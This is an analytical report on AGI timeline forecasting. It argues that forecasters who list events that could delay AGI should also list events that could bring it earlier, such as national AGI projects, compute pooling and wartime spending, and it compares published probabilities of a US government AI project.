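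Forecasters may also give too much weight to events that come to mind easily. Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which students and members of the League of Women Voters estimated how many Americans die each year from various causes. They put tornado deaths at 564, when the actual figure was about 99, and diabetes deaths at 1,476, when it was nearly 39,000. Forecasters may likewise overestimate the chance of wars and pandemics, which are vivid, and underestimate the chance of slower growth in spending, which is less so. But a modern Manhattan Project is vivid too, so vividness alone doesn't favour delays over boosts.

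### People also neglect delays

The evidence so far suggests that listing only delays could exaggerate them. But the planning fallacy is a long-standing reason to think that people need reminding of delays. It is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take, even when similar projects have run late before. Newby-Clark and colleagues (2000) studied it and put their main finding in their paper's title, *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios While Predicting Task Completion Times*. If AGI forecasters do the same, their baseline is too early, and a list of delays moves it closer to the truth.

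How well this applies depends on where the baseline comes from. The planning fallacy concerns people imagining how their own work will go, which is roughly what researchers at an AI company do when they predict when they will automate their jobs. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that some company researchers it respects still predicted automated AI research sooner than the group did, and were doubling down in public and in private. The group gave this a little weight, but noted that many other researchers expect it to take longer. I would move a forecast by researchers predicting their own progress somewhat later to account for neglected delays.

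A trend measures how fast progress went with setbacks included, so failed training runs and late data centres in the measured years have already lowered the growth rate that the forecaster extends. Adding extra time for ordinary project delays would count them twice. The forecaster still has to consider kinds of delay that didn't occur in the measured years, such as a war that stops chip production.

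Even for a forecast based on plans, listing only delays would correct the planning fallacy by the right amount only by luck. A forecaster who puts the chance of war at 20% is trying to estimate the chance of war. The planning fallacy might call for a correction of six months or six years, and nothing ensures that the delay added for war will match it. It would be better to correct the baseline directly, for instance by checking how late the same person's earlier predictions came true.

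### Early deadlines and the shape of the curve

Apart from psychology, there is a purely mathematical reason why delays and boosts of the same size don't always cancel.

Let F(t) be the baseline probability that AGI arrives by date t. If an event delays AGI by d years, only arrivals originally due by t − d still meet a deadline at t, so the probability becomes F(t − d). If an event saves d years, it becomes F(t + d). When the two events can't both happen and each has probability p, the forecast is

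F(t) + p × [F(t + d) + F(t − d) − 2F(t)]

The bracket is positive where F curves upward, meaning each year adds more probability than the year before. It is zero where F is a straight line and negative where F is levelling off.

A forecast might give AGI a 0.5%, 1% and 2% chance of arriving by three dates spaced three years apart, with the deadline at the middle date. A three-year delay lowers the chance of meeting the deadline from 1% to 0.5%, and a three-year boost raises it from 1% to 2%. The average of those two values is 1.25%, higher than the 1% without any event. The table compares this example with two deadlines in the toy forecast from the start of the report, which spreads arrival evenly over 2031 to 2040.

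| Deadline | After a three-year delay | No event | After a three-year boost | Average of the two shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the early tail | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 1.25% |
| At the median (end of 2035) | 20% | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Late (end of 2039) | 60% | 90% | 100% | 80% |

At the median, equal shifts earlier and later cancel exactly, but only because the toy forecast spreads probability evenly around that year. In a realistic forecast with a long late tail, the most likely year usually comes before the median. The cumulative probability F rises more and more slowly after the most likely year, so equal shifts slightly lower the probability of AGI by the median year.

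Boosts still matter near the median, because they cancel the delays only if the forecaster includes both. With a 10% chance of each, the toy forecast for 2035 stays at 50%. If the forecaster includes only the delay, it falls to 47%, an error of three percentage points. In the early tail, the same omission gives 0.95% instead of 1.05%, an error of only a tenth of a point. The early error is larger relative to the correct forecast, so which error is worse depends on what someone wants to use the forecast for.

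This also explains how Christiano could expect disruptions to slow progress more often than not, yet also expect them to raise tiny probabilities by adding uncertainty. Suppose a disruption has a 60% chance of delaying AGI by three years and a 40% chance of bringing it forward by three years. In the early-tail example, it would raise the probability from 1% to 0.6 × 0.5% + 0.4 × 2% = 1.1%.

This holds only while delays make up less than two thirds of disruptions. At two thirds the effects cancel, and above that the probability falls. The threshold rises with the size of the shift. If F keeps doubling every three years, a six-year shift changes 1% to either 0.25% or 4%, so delays would have to make up 80% of disruptions to cancel the boosts. Bigger shifts therefore make it more likely that Christiano is right on both counts, provided that a boost can save six years.

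A forecaster who gives a tiny probability has another reason to worry about uncertainty. Slovic and colleagues report that when people set bounds that should contain the true value 98% of the time, the true value falls outside them in 20 to 50% of cases. When seven well-known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could get before the clay under it gave way, they set bounds meant to have a 50% chance of being right, and all seven missed. If a timeline forecast is similarly too narrow, it gives too little probability to the earliest dates. A list of delays widens the forecast only towards later dates, so it doesn't correct this.

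### The case for listing only delays

Some forecasters would say they have good reasons for leaving out boosts. I think three of those reasons are serious, and each holds for some forecasts but not others.

Destruction is quicker than construction. A missile can disable a chip factory in an afternoon, but building another takes years. So a war can delay AGI that was due next year, while a new programme to build factories can't make it arrive sooner.

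This argument is right about factories, but it applies less well to other common entries on a list of delays. A regulation has to get through a legislature, and a depression causes delay by leading investors to wait, which is no more sudden than leading them to spend. A state can also speed up development before building anything new, by reassigning existing chips and researchers. Destroying hardware doesn't destroy the algorithms, so a country that rebuilds its data centres doesn't have to start the research again. The argument supports giving boosts that depend on construction a smaller and later effect in the forecast, and it is strongest when AGI is only a few years away.

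The second reason is that a delay has no upper limit, but an acceleration can't save more than the time remaining. Suppose an automated coder would otherwise arrive in mid-2028, Kokotajlo's median as of April 2026. A programme that begins in January 2027 could save only a year and a half even if it succeeded immediately, while a war could delay the coder by ten or thirty years.

This has a large effect on the average arrival date. A 10% chance of a thirty-year delay adds three years to the average, while a 10% chance of saving eighteen months subtracts less than two months. But forecasters usually publish medians and deadline probabilities rather than averages. Once a delay is long enough to push arrival past a deadline, making it longer doesn't change the probability of meeting that deadline. In the toy forecast, any delay of five years or more moves every arrival past the end of 2035, so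 a fifty-year delay lowers the probability of arrival by then no more than a five-year delay does.

Delays can lower a deadline probability F by at most F, and boosts can raise it by at most 1 − F. If the forecast is 90%, delays can lower it by up to 90 points and boosts can raise it by only 10, so listing only delays is a reasonable shortcut. If the forecast is 1%, delays can lower it by only 1 point and boosts can raise it by up to 99, so the same shortcut leaves out the larger possible change. In the early-tail example above, an event that made AGI permanently impossible would lower the forecast by one percentage point, exactly as much as a three-year boost would raise it. The unlimited length of delays therefore matters least when the forecast probability is lowest.

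The third reason is that the trend already reflects competition between companies. The AI Futures Project noted in April that Anthropic's annualised revenue had kept growing about tenfold a year, into the $10 billion range. A forecaster who extends a trend like that doesn't need to add an "investment boom" as a separate accelerating event.

I find this convincing for commercial competition. But the trend reflects ordinary obstacles as well as ordinary accelerators. The years that forecasters usually extrapolate from included a pandemic, a chip shortage, a steep rise in interest rates and American restrictions on chip exports to China. By the same reasoning, another pandemic of that size doesn't belong on the list of delays. That leaves events more extreme than anything in the data, such as a war that closes TSMC's factories among the delays, or a government takeover of the leading AI companies'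 compute among the accelerators. The argument doesn't justify listing the war and leaving out the takeover.

The argument also fails if the trend can continue only with government funding. In that case the forecaster has assumed that this funding will come without giving it a probability, and the forecast could be too early.

The three reasons are strongest for a forecast that uses a recent trend to argue that AGI will probably arrive soon. They are much weaker for a forecast that gives AGI a very low probability of arriving by an early deadline. Unfortunately, forecasts of the second kind are the ones that tend to list many derailments.

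### The record of past forecasts

The record so far is mixed on whether forecasts that list only delays have turned out too late, so it doesn't settle the question.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) reports that recent benchmark performance suggests the median expert substantially underestimates progress. By contrast, the AI Futures Project has graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, against events and found that progress has been slower than the scenario predicted. In April 2026 it put the actual pace at roughly 65% of the scenario's.

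The same April update also contains evidence in the opposite direction. Over the previous three to five months, AI coding had progressed faster than the group expected, and its medians for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks moved about a year and a half earlier. So the group published a scenario that predicted faster progress than occurred, but its later forecasts predicted progress that was too slow.

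Neither result is much evidence about how listing events affects a forecast. An expert who underestimates progress on a benchmark over a year or two has probably misjudged how quickly models were improving. There was no war over Taiwan and no national AGI project in that time, so the expert would have made the same error after listing delays, boosts or nothing. Doing well on a benchmark is also a long way from AGI, and an expert could predict one too late and the other too early.

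The *AI 2027* comparison has a different problem. The authors' medians were later than the scenario's dates, so they roughly expected progress to fall behind it. The scenario also has China consolidating its AI projects, which would have sped up progress but doesn't seem to have happened. That might explain a little of the gap, but we can't use a single figure for the overall pace to separate its effect from those of slower research or lower spending.

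Even a much longer record would be hard to interpret. Suppose a forecaster correctly puts the chance of a derailing war at 30%. The forecast will look too late in the seven out of ten possible histories without such a war, and too early in the other three. We have only one history to check, and so far it contains neither the big derailments nor the big boosts.

Researchers could test this directly before AGI arrives. They could give forecasters the same evidence about trends and randomly assign them to list delays, boosts, both, or neither. If the median forecast was two years later in the group that listed only delays than in the group that listed nothing, and the group that listed both showed no such shift, the result would show how much a one-sided list moves a forecast, but not which group was right.

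## Listing the events that could bring AGI earlier

Lists of delays tend to name specific causes, such as an invasion of Taiwan or a severe depression, and explain how each would slow AI down. Accelerating events are often listed in terms like "more government support", which are too vague to assign a probability to. A useful entry states what would trigger the event, who would act and which input to AI development would change. It should also include anything that might cancel the effect, because most of the accelerating events that people write about would also slow AI down in some ways.

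### Six boosts

| Boost | Possible trigger | Who acts | What changes | What could cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AGI project | Leaders conclude that AGI is close | US or Chinese government | Money, chips, talent | Security clearances, reorganisation, a decision to stop |
| Emergency powers over supply | War, or a shortage that holds up a state project | US president | Who gets chips, power and data centres | Legal challenges |
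| Pooling of private compute | Government pressure, fear of a rival | Governments and AI companies | Chips and algorithms available to the leading project | Chips that don't work well together |
| Looser rules on energy and data | A power shortage, a rival's announcement | Legislators and agencies | Permits, power, training data | Slow construction, lawsuits |
| Wartime spending | A war between major powers | Governments at war | Money, factories, research staff | Destroyed factories, other military priorities |
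| Race shock | News of a rival's programme | The rival's competitors | Nothing directly, but it can set off the other five | Sabotage, or an agreement to slow down |

These six events are closely linked. A race shock might lead to a national AGI project, which might then use emergency powers to pool the companies' chips. A forecaster who gave each of these four events a separate probability and added up their effects would count the same crash programme four times. It's safer to estimate the probability of the whole chain and use the separate entries to judge how strong the resulting programme would be.

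All six also depend on governments. The cheap theoretical discovery that Levin and Maas describe belongs on the list too, but it has no obvious trigger to watch for.

Emergency powers would redistribute existing chips rather than add new ones. The main American example is the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War era. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) explains in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that the government can use the act to make companies accept contracts needed for national defence, and that it lets the president control how essential materials, services and facilities are distributed. The government could reserve so much compute for its own project that nobody else could train a frontier model, without formally nationalising any company. Whether this would work in practice is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

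Even if using the Act worked, it would mostly move existing chips around. In *AI 2027*, the White House draws up a plan to use the Act to give the data centres of trailing American companies to OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional leading company. That would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20% to 50%. The leading project would have two and a half times as much compute without any increase in the world's total, and the government could only do this once.

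Pooling also tends to capture only some of a country's chips, so a forecaster who assumes that a national project would have all of them is assuming too much. When China pools its compute in the same scenario, the collective led by DeepCent, its fictional leading company, at first gets almost half of the country's AI chips. The rest run services like social networks and recommendation systems, or sit in clusters too small and scattered to be much use. China's chips also come from different manufacturers and generations, which makes it harder to run them as one system.

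Governments have milder options than a merger. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND exercise in which participants were told that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months, and had to recommend a response for the US president. Participants often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and they also saw opportunities to give AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. A list that includes only a full national project would omit these measures.

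The participants who worried most about safety wanted the opposite, an entente with China, even if America gave up some of its advantage. A race shock in Beijing could be just as unpredictable. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Chinese leaders might look for ways to slow the United States down if they concluded that it was nearing a breakthrough. The shock could also come without a spy. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, the more seriously people take the claim that frontier AI could have catastrophic military effects, the stronger the case for American controls on China becomes. China could then conclude that American labs are effectively part of a national-security project.

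A war would speed up AGI only if leaders thought AGI mattered to the outcome and could arrive in time, because a government at war spends money on whatever it thinks will win. In the Second World War, the most expensive American weapons research programme was the B-29 bomber, which cost more than the Manhattan Project.

To judge whether a government programme belongs on the list, a forecaster should ask which input it would change for the developers closest to AGI, because its name is a poor guide to its effect. The executive order behind the American government's Genesis Mission of November 2025 calls it "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", but an article in the Hamiltonian Journal describes it as a scientific platform for government laboratories, with no mechanism for bringing in private companies' scaling.

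### What the scenarios assume about speed

Scenarios are the obvious place to look for boosts, but some deliberately leave out state action. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* describes five possible futures, none of which includes policy intervention by the UK government, because officials use them to test such policies. If a scenario like this doesn't include a crash programme, that isn't evidence that its writers thought one unlikely.

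The most important difference among scenarios with a state programme is whether the programme makes AGI arrive earlier or starts because AGI is already close.

Levin and Maas give the clearest example of a programme that would bring AGI earlier. In their account, the state acts while most of the engineering remains to be done. If AGI would otherwise take ten years, their sprint of 3.5 to 8 years would save 2 to 6.5 years, but it would save nothing if AGI would otherwise take three.

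Levin and Maas's range also assumes at least a tenfold increase in resources over existing projects, which would cost far more now than in 2020. Ten times Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in late 2026 would be about $400 billion a year, so the $80 billion they had in mind would no longer pay for a sprint as they defined it.

The best-known story of an American AGI project is *The Project* (2024), an essay in the series *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He predicts that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In his scenario, the leading labs merge more or less voluntarily, Congress provides trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure location. He expects an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, to be under way by 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence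 by 2030.

Aschenbrenner expects the government project to build its computing cluster in record time, but he also expects the government to start it because AGI is already in sight. By then, he expects companies to have trained models on clusters costing over $100 billion, and AI agents to be automating software engineering and other office work. He argues for the project mainly on grounds of security, safety and a proper chain of command. He doesn't estimate how many years it would save, and his timetable leaves few to save. If companies would have reached AGI by the end of 2028, a project that started in January 2028 could save at most a year.

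He also expects the government to act late. He compares this to Covid, when officials did very little for weeks and Congress then appropriated more than 10% of GDP, and to the atomic bomb. Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, but the full-scale American effort began only in December 1941, and the physicist Leo Szilard believed that slow officials had delayed the project by at least a year.

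*AI 2027* includes both a Chinese and an American response, and neither clearly brings the first AGI forward. China begins nationalising its AI research in 2026 because it is falling behind. DeepCent starts about six months behind OpenBrain, and the gap shrinks to two months by August 2027, partly because China stole an OpenBrain model. Even then, DeepCent progresses half as fast as OpenBrain, mainly because it has less compute. A programme that helps the second-place country changes the date of the first AGI only if that country overtakes the leader or scares the leader into going faster.

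The American response comes even later. In February 2027, the president considers nationalising OpenBrain, but his advisers tell him it would ruin a successful company, so he only adds security requirements to its defence contract. OpenBrain has a superhuman coder by March and announces in July that it has achieved AGI. The plan to use the Defense Production Act comes in August, too late to change the date of AGI, though it could still affect how quickly superintelligence follows.

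The race affects the scenario's timeline partly by preventing delays. In July, trailing American companies push for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain down but fail because OpenBrain has the president's support. In September, OpenBrain's safety team wants to stop using its newest model, but a pause could hand the lead to China. A forecaster should account for the prevented delays by lowering the chance of a regulatory derailment. If the baseline assumes that nobody slows AI down, the forecast already includes this effect.

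Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe a "US National Project" that draws on Aschenbrenner's story. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that favours an international halt to frontier AI, and they consider the project likely but far too dangerous. They think bringing other developers into the project could speed it up and extend its lead. Here too, the government acts once it recognises the possibility of human-level AI, and it aims for systems far smarter than human experts. Much of the acceleration could therefore come after AGI, which would bring forward the date of superintelligence but not the date of AGI.

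Similarly, in the second turn of the RAND exercise, a leading American company claims to have crossed the threshold to AGI and asks the government for support. By then, government money could affect what happens next, but it couldn't make the company reach that threshold sooner.

More recent scenarios also focus on who is ahead. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* opens in early 2027 with a four-way race, and three American companies are competing for markets and investment. A forecaster's baseline would already include much of that competition. Anthropic uses its two published scenarios for 2028 to argue for protecting America's lead in chips. In both, it expects transformative AI to have arrived by then, so the policies it discusses mainly affect which country leads.

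The scenarios therefore support a large boost only under fairly narrow conditions. If a government waits until AGI is in sight, it can be confident that the money will help, but there is little time left to save. Acting ten years ahead could save years, but the government would need some other reason to act, such as a war or a rival's programme, and it may well be too early. Levin and Maas point out that the United States could have spent 40% of its GDP on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932 and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935. They also cite the American defence research agency DARPA, which spent about $100 million a year on its Strategic Computing Initiative from 1983 to 1993. It was pursuing what people would now call AGI, with only a very primitive understanding of what that would require.

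### What could cancel a boost

Descriptions of national projects also include many ways the projects would slow research. Aschenbrenner expects extreme vetting, constant monitoring, less freedom to leave, and work inside a SCIF, a facility built for handling classified information. In *AI 2027*, everyone working on OpenBrain's models must get a security clearance within two months. Some foreigners, people with suspect political views and employees sympathetic to AI safety lose their jobs or get sidelined. This slows OpenBrain relatively little because AI already does most of the research. A project that started years earlier would depend much more on the people it excluded.

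Levin and Maas warn that a government in a sprint might change its rules on immigration, intellectual property and exports in ways that also disrupt research at companies and universities outside the project. If one of them would otherwise have made an important discovery, the project could slow AGI down even while its own work sped up.

How much these delays matter depends on how far away AGI is. Suppose a project stops all relevant work while people move, merge their software and wait for clearances, and then doubles the speed of progress.

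| Time to AGI without the project | No standstill | Three-month standstill | One-year standstill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5 years earlier | 4 years 9 months earlier | 4 years earlier |
| 2 years | 1 year earlier | 9 months earlier | No change |
| 1 year | 6 months earlier | 3 months earlier | 6 months later |

A year of disruption matters little to a project that starts a decade before AGI, but it wipes out the entire gain of one that starts two years before. This is a serious problem for projects like Aschenbrenner's, which start when AGI is close. He says an earlier start would be better, because the government would need a couple of years to improve security and build a functioning merged lab. However, this argument assumes a complete standstill, which is extreme. A sensible government might let the companies' main training runs continue while it sorted out the rest.

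Rivals could cause further delays. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) describes frontier AI research as vulnerable to espionage and sabotage, particularly by China. Barnett and Scher expect a national project to alarm other countries, which could join the race or threaten to sabotage it. In a separate scenario they describe, AI development stays slow because countries keep threatening to sabotage each other. In *AI 2027*, though, American cyberattacks on DeepCent do no serious immediate damage, because China has moved much of its compute to a well-defended site.

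A race might also lead to war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing could encourage countries to automate decisions about nuclear weapons and make them fear that the balance of power is shifting. A forecaster who adds a race to the list of boosts should therefore consider raising the probability of war in the list of derailments.

The project could also deliberately slow down. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that it pass formal safety checkpoints before moving to the next stage of development, and that a board of technical experts have legal authority over decisions such as whether to train a new model. A government in a hurry might ignore these recommendations. Aschenbrenner imagines leaders having to decide whether to delay a training run by three months because the safety results are ambiguous, just as intelligence reports suggest that China has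 stolen the model.

The most extreme reversal would be a national project that gives up on building AGI, which could cause one of the longest delays on anyone's list. Barnett and Scher suggest that if the project's leaders decided their strategy was too dangerous, they could switch to designing the technology needed to enforce a halt. Centralisation would make it easier to stop American AI development, because the government would have fewer developers to coordinate.

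The delays from clearances and reorganisation belong in the same entry as the project that causes them. If a forecaster lists them as separate derailments, the forecast will also count them in futures where the project never happens. It's better to estimate the project's net effect and allow for some chance that it is a delay.

### One event in both directions: a war over Taiwan

A Taiwan war would affect AI through several inputs, and not all in the same direction. The clearest effect is the loss of Taiwanese chips. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that the United States might keep much of its compute advantage over China, because it would have TSMC's factory in Arizona, Intel's production and a larger existing stock of chips. Even then, both countries would have fewer new chips than without a war.

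The economic damage would add to the delay. At a hearing covered by Defense One (2025), a witness warned that a Chinese takeover of Taiwan would cause a "global depression" by cutting off the supply of advanced chips. Forecasters such as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list war and depression separately, so they must avoid counting a depression caused by the war twice.

Vision of Humanity, a website on peace and conflict research, suggests that the United States, the EU, South Korea and Japan could come out of such a crisis stronger. They could speed up chip-making plans that bureaucracy and limited capacity are holding back. This would have an accelerating effect, but much of the new capacity would only replace what the war had destroyed. It would bring AGI forward compared with the baseline only if total production overtook what it would have been in peacetime early enough to make up for the lost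 years.

Whether the war also leads to secret national projects depends partly on timing. The Taiwan post points out that the war could start for reasons unrelated to AI, before leaders on either side take AGI seriously. If they never do, the war only delays AGI. A Chinese blockade of Taiwan without an invasion could also end in a deal that loosened American export controls. China would then have better chips than before, and AI development there might speed up.

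All of these effects depend on the same war, so the war should appear on the list once, with a probability for each of the main ways it could turn out. In the toy forecast, a 25% chance of a war that delays AGI by four years lowered the probability of AGI by the end of 2035 from 50% to 40%. Suppose that 40% of such wars also lead to a crash programme that wins back two of the four years. If there is a war, the probability of AGI by the end of 2035 is then

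0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 30% = 18%

and the overall forecast is 0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 18%, or 42%. The crash programme makes up a fifth of what the war took away.

A forecaster might instead leave the war as a pure delay and list the crash programme as a separate boost, with a 10% chance (25% × 40%) of saving two years. This happens to give the same 42% for 2035, but for the end of 2032 it gives 16.5% instead of the correct 15%. In this example, no future with a war can have AGI before 2033, even with the crash programme. The extra 1.5 points come from applying the programme's two-year saving to futures without a war.

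## Judging how likely a state mobilisation is, and when it would start

Published probabilities of a government AI project run from 11% to 77%, mostly because they describe different events. Some cover any $10 billion investment, while others cover only a project that builds the first AGI. Before using one of these numbers, a forecaster has to know how much state action it covers. The forecaster also needs a start date, because a programme that begins a year before AGI can't save much time.

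### Three grades of mobilisation

It helps to sort state action by what it changes for the developers closest to AGI.

| Grade | What the government does | What changes for leading developers |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Speeds up permits, removes rules, puts someone in charge | How quickly they can build data centres and power plants |
| Subsidy | Pays for chips, power or research, or moves a developer up the queue for them | How much they can buy, and how soon |
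| Pooling | Puts several developers' compute and staff under state direction | The size of the largest single project |

The boundaries are rough. A contract with one company is a subsidy if the company still decides what to train, but it comes close to pooling if officials decide that and give the company its rivals' chips.

The grades describe how deeply a government gets involved, so the forecaster has to judge separately whether that involvement would bring AGI forward or delay it. An office that speeds up permits for data centres and an office that reviews training runs before they start both count as coordination, but only the permit office is likely to bring AGI forward.

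### The workshop forecast

The most careful forecast of a government project comes from a three-hour online workshop that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) ran before 2026 and reported in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*. The organisers asked six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy to assume that "AIR-10" is first developed in the United States by the end of 2035, and to estimate the probability that a project led by the US government builds and acquires it.

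AIR-10 is an AI system that makes leading research teams ten times faster at improving algorithms and architectures. In principle, a test could give some teams one week with the system and others ten weeks without any AI newer than 2022, then have judges compare the results without knowing which were which. AIR-10 is narrower than AGI as this report defines it, though Aschenbrenner uses "AGI" to mean something very similar to AIR-10.

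A project counts as government-led only if the government decides when to start and stop developing the model and gets a copy that it can deploy as it likes. If the president could halt a company's training run but never did, and the company kept the model, the project wouldn't count. A law that made companies hand over finished models wouldn't make their projects government-led either.

The workshop followed the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). Participants first made their own estimates, then saw everyone else's numbers and reasons along with data on past technologies. After a discussion, they revised their estimates, and the organisers averaged the revised numbers without asking anyone to agree.

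The participants' average estimate was 34%, with forecasters averaging 28% and policy experts 40%. Each participant also gave a 90% interval for what a perfectly rational forecaster with all the available information would answer, and these intervals averaged 11% to 61%. The discussion hardly changed anyone's mind.

Participants also divided the 34% among five forms the project could take:

- a consortium of several labs under government leadership (14%)
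- a voluntary contract with a single company (9%)
- a government lab that does the work from beginning to end (4%)
- nationalisation of a company partway through the work (4%)
- legal compulsion of a single company (3%)

Entering 34% in a forecast as the chance of a boost would be a mistake. The chance that the US government starts a serious project is probably higher, because the 34% excludes subsidies and projects that lose to a private company. But it also includes some projects that would save no time. If the government nationalised a company three months before it finished AIR-10, the project would count as government-led, and AIR-10 might even arrive later than it would have otherwise.

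The 34% is also conditional on AIR-10 appearing in the United States by 2035. If a reader gives that a 60% chance, the probability of a government-led AIR-10 by 2035 is 0.6 × 34%, or about 20%.

### Other probabilities

Forecasters on the website Metaculus are more sceptical. One of its questions, *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI* (2021), is whether that group will belong to a government project. The forecast barely changed despite two years of government announcements, going from 10% in October 2024 to 11% in late October 2026.

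Part of the gap between 11% and 34% may come from definitions. Metaculus forecasters also give an 87% chance that the group behind the first AGI will belong to a for-profit corporation. That figure and their 11% add up to 98%, which suggests that most forecasters treat corporate and government development as mutually exclusive. But a company that builds AGI under a government contract could count as both, and the workshop counted such contracts as government-led if they met its two conditions.

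Other forecasts cover state action whether or not it produces the first AGI. In October 2025, Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) gave a 20% chance that the government would take over a company or project before 2029. The remaining forecasts come from Manifold, where people bet with play money. Manifold's *"Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029?* takes its conditions from Aschenbrenner's scenario, including at least 200 researchers at a secure location. Manifold's *US or China has created a public AI "Manhattan Project"* copies a question by the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini and only requires a government to invest at least $10 billion in a single AI project, or to do something equivalent, such as forcing several labs to merge.

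| Event | Lowest grade that would count | Probability | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government project builds and acquires the first AIR-10, if it appears in the US by 2035 | State-directed contract | 34% | IAPS workshop, 11 people |
| A government project develops the first AGI | Depends on "government project" | 11% | Metaculus, October 2026, 97 people |
| US government takes control of an AI company or project before 2029 | Control of one company | 20% | Metaculus, October 2025, 82 people |
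| US project with 200 or more researchers at a secure site before 2029 | Pooling | 35% | Manifold, January 2025, 42 people |
| US or China puts $10 billion into one AI project by 2028 | Subsidy | 59% | Manifold, April 2026, 7 people |

The $10 billion question reaches 77% by 2030, but it has only seven traders, and $10 billion is a low threshold. One trader commented that it "is nothing". Anthropic was spending about four times that much each year on compute and infrastructure in late 2026. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* calculates that the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would come to about twelve times as much today. A forecaster could accept the 77% and still expect spending of $10 billion to have almost no effect on the date of AGI.

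The play-money forecasts for larger interventions look too high. In February 2025, Manifold traders gave a 42% chance that the US would nationalise a top AI lab by 2030. The workshop participants gave nationalisation 4%. Their question was much narrower, because it only counted a takeover midway through the work on AIR-10, but that probably doesn't explain a tenfold difference. Several participants pointed out that private lobbyists and the public would oppose nationalisation.

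### When forecasters expect a project

In 2020 a Metaculus user named Anthony opened the question *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?* The earliest forecast discussed here, from 70 forecasters, had a median of April 2029 and put more than a fifth of the probability after 2049. By October 2025, with 89 forecasters, the median was 22 November 2027. A year later, with 91 forecasters, it was 19 February 2028, and the middle half of the forecast ran from 10 July 2026 to July 2033.

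The lower quartile of that last forecast is July 2026, so by late October at least 25% of the probability was on dates that had already passed, although the question was still open. Some forecasters may think a project has already begun and that Metaculus will eventually recognise it. Others have probably not updated their forecasts.

A reader who is sure that no such project has started can remove the 25% and rescale the rest. The chance of a launch by February 2028 then drops from 50% to 25/75, or 33%, and the chance by July 2033 drops from 75% to 67%. The median falls between those dates, plausibly around 2030. The question's resolution criteria are also worth checking against the grades above, because "Manhattan/Apollo project" could mean anything from a large subsidy to full pooling.

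### What Washington has done so far

The American government has used the language of a national project much more than it has changed who controls the compute.

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress set up a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, agreed that America should lead but wanted a broader effort modelled on Apollo. The commission can only advise Congress. In May 2025, bettors in the Manifold market *U.S. Congress approves funding for Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* put the chance that Congress would approve at least $50 billion for the idea by the end of June at 5%.

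The first clear steps towards mobilisation involved coordination. In July 2025 Trump ordered faster federal permits for data centres, which should help the companies build sooner if permits are what is delaying them.

The Genesis Mission followed that November. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* page describes it as a science initiative that brings 15 federal agencies together with industry, universities and the national laboratories. *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that the Department of Energy chose the first 278 projects in July 2026 from more than 5,000 applications. Universities lead 168 of them and companies lead 19. The subjects include nuclear energy, new materials and quantum computing. The White House has put the federal commitment at over $5 billion.

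Genesis is therefore a subsidy, though mainly for scientists who use AI. It would fail Carlini's low bar both because it has half the money and because it spreads that money over hundreds of projects. An opinion column, Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), reports that several leading developers have themselves committed $2.4 billion in compute to the mission. That compute will be used for science when it could have been used to train the next model, which is a cost to the developers, though a small one compared with their budgets.

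On 4 October 2026 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, named after his preferred term for AI. According to his post, which ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) prints in full, the force is to coordinate the government's effort to keep America in the lead. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, runs it with three other officials. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, it has 120 days to report on AI risks, cybersecurity, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. It will also consider whether AI labs should have to tell the government about security breaches. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* adds that the charter includes finding ways to respond to incidents under existing authorities.

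None of the force's reported tasks involves building or buying a model, so for now its role is coordination. Its report is due around 1 February 2027, counting from the announcement. A proposal to fund a training cluster or direct how the companies use their chips would be a good reason to raise the probability of a boost, but a duty to report breaches would not.

In November, the Justice Department also set up a task force to protect American AI from fraud and foreign interference, and a week later the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) quotes Attorney General Todd Blanche as saying that "American innovators" would continue to power development, so the department doesn't seem to be planning to take over their companies. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence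 Office* (2026) reports that the office's existing programmes and partnerships continue unchanged. The new name follows an executive order on terminology, and Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, notes that some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate. A forecaster who searches the news for "superintelligence" programmes will now find a lot of ordinary AI work under that label.

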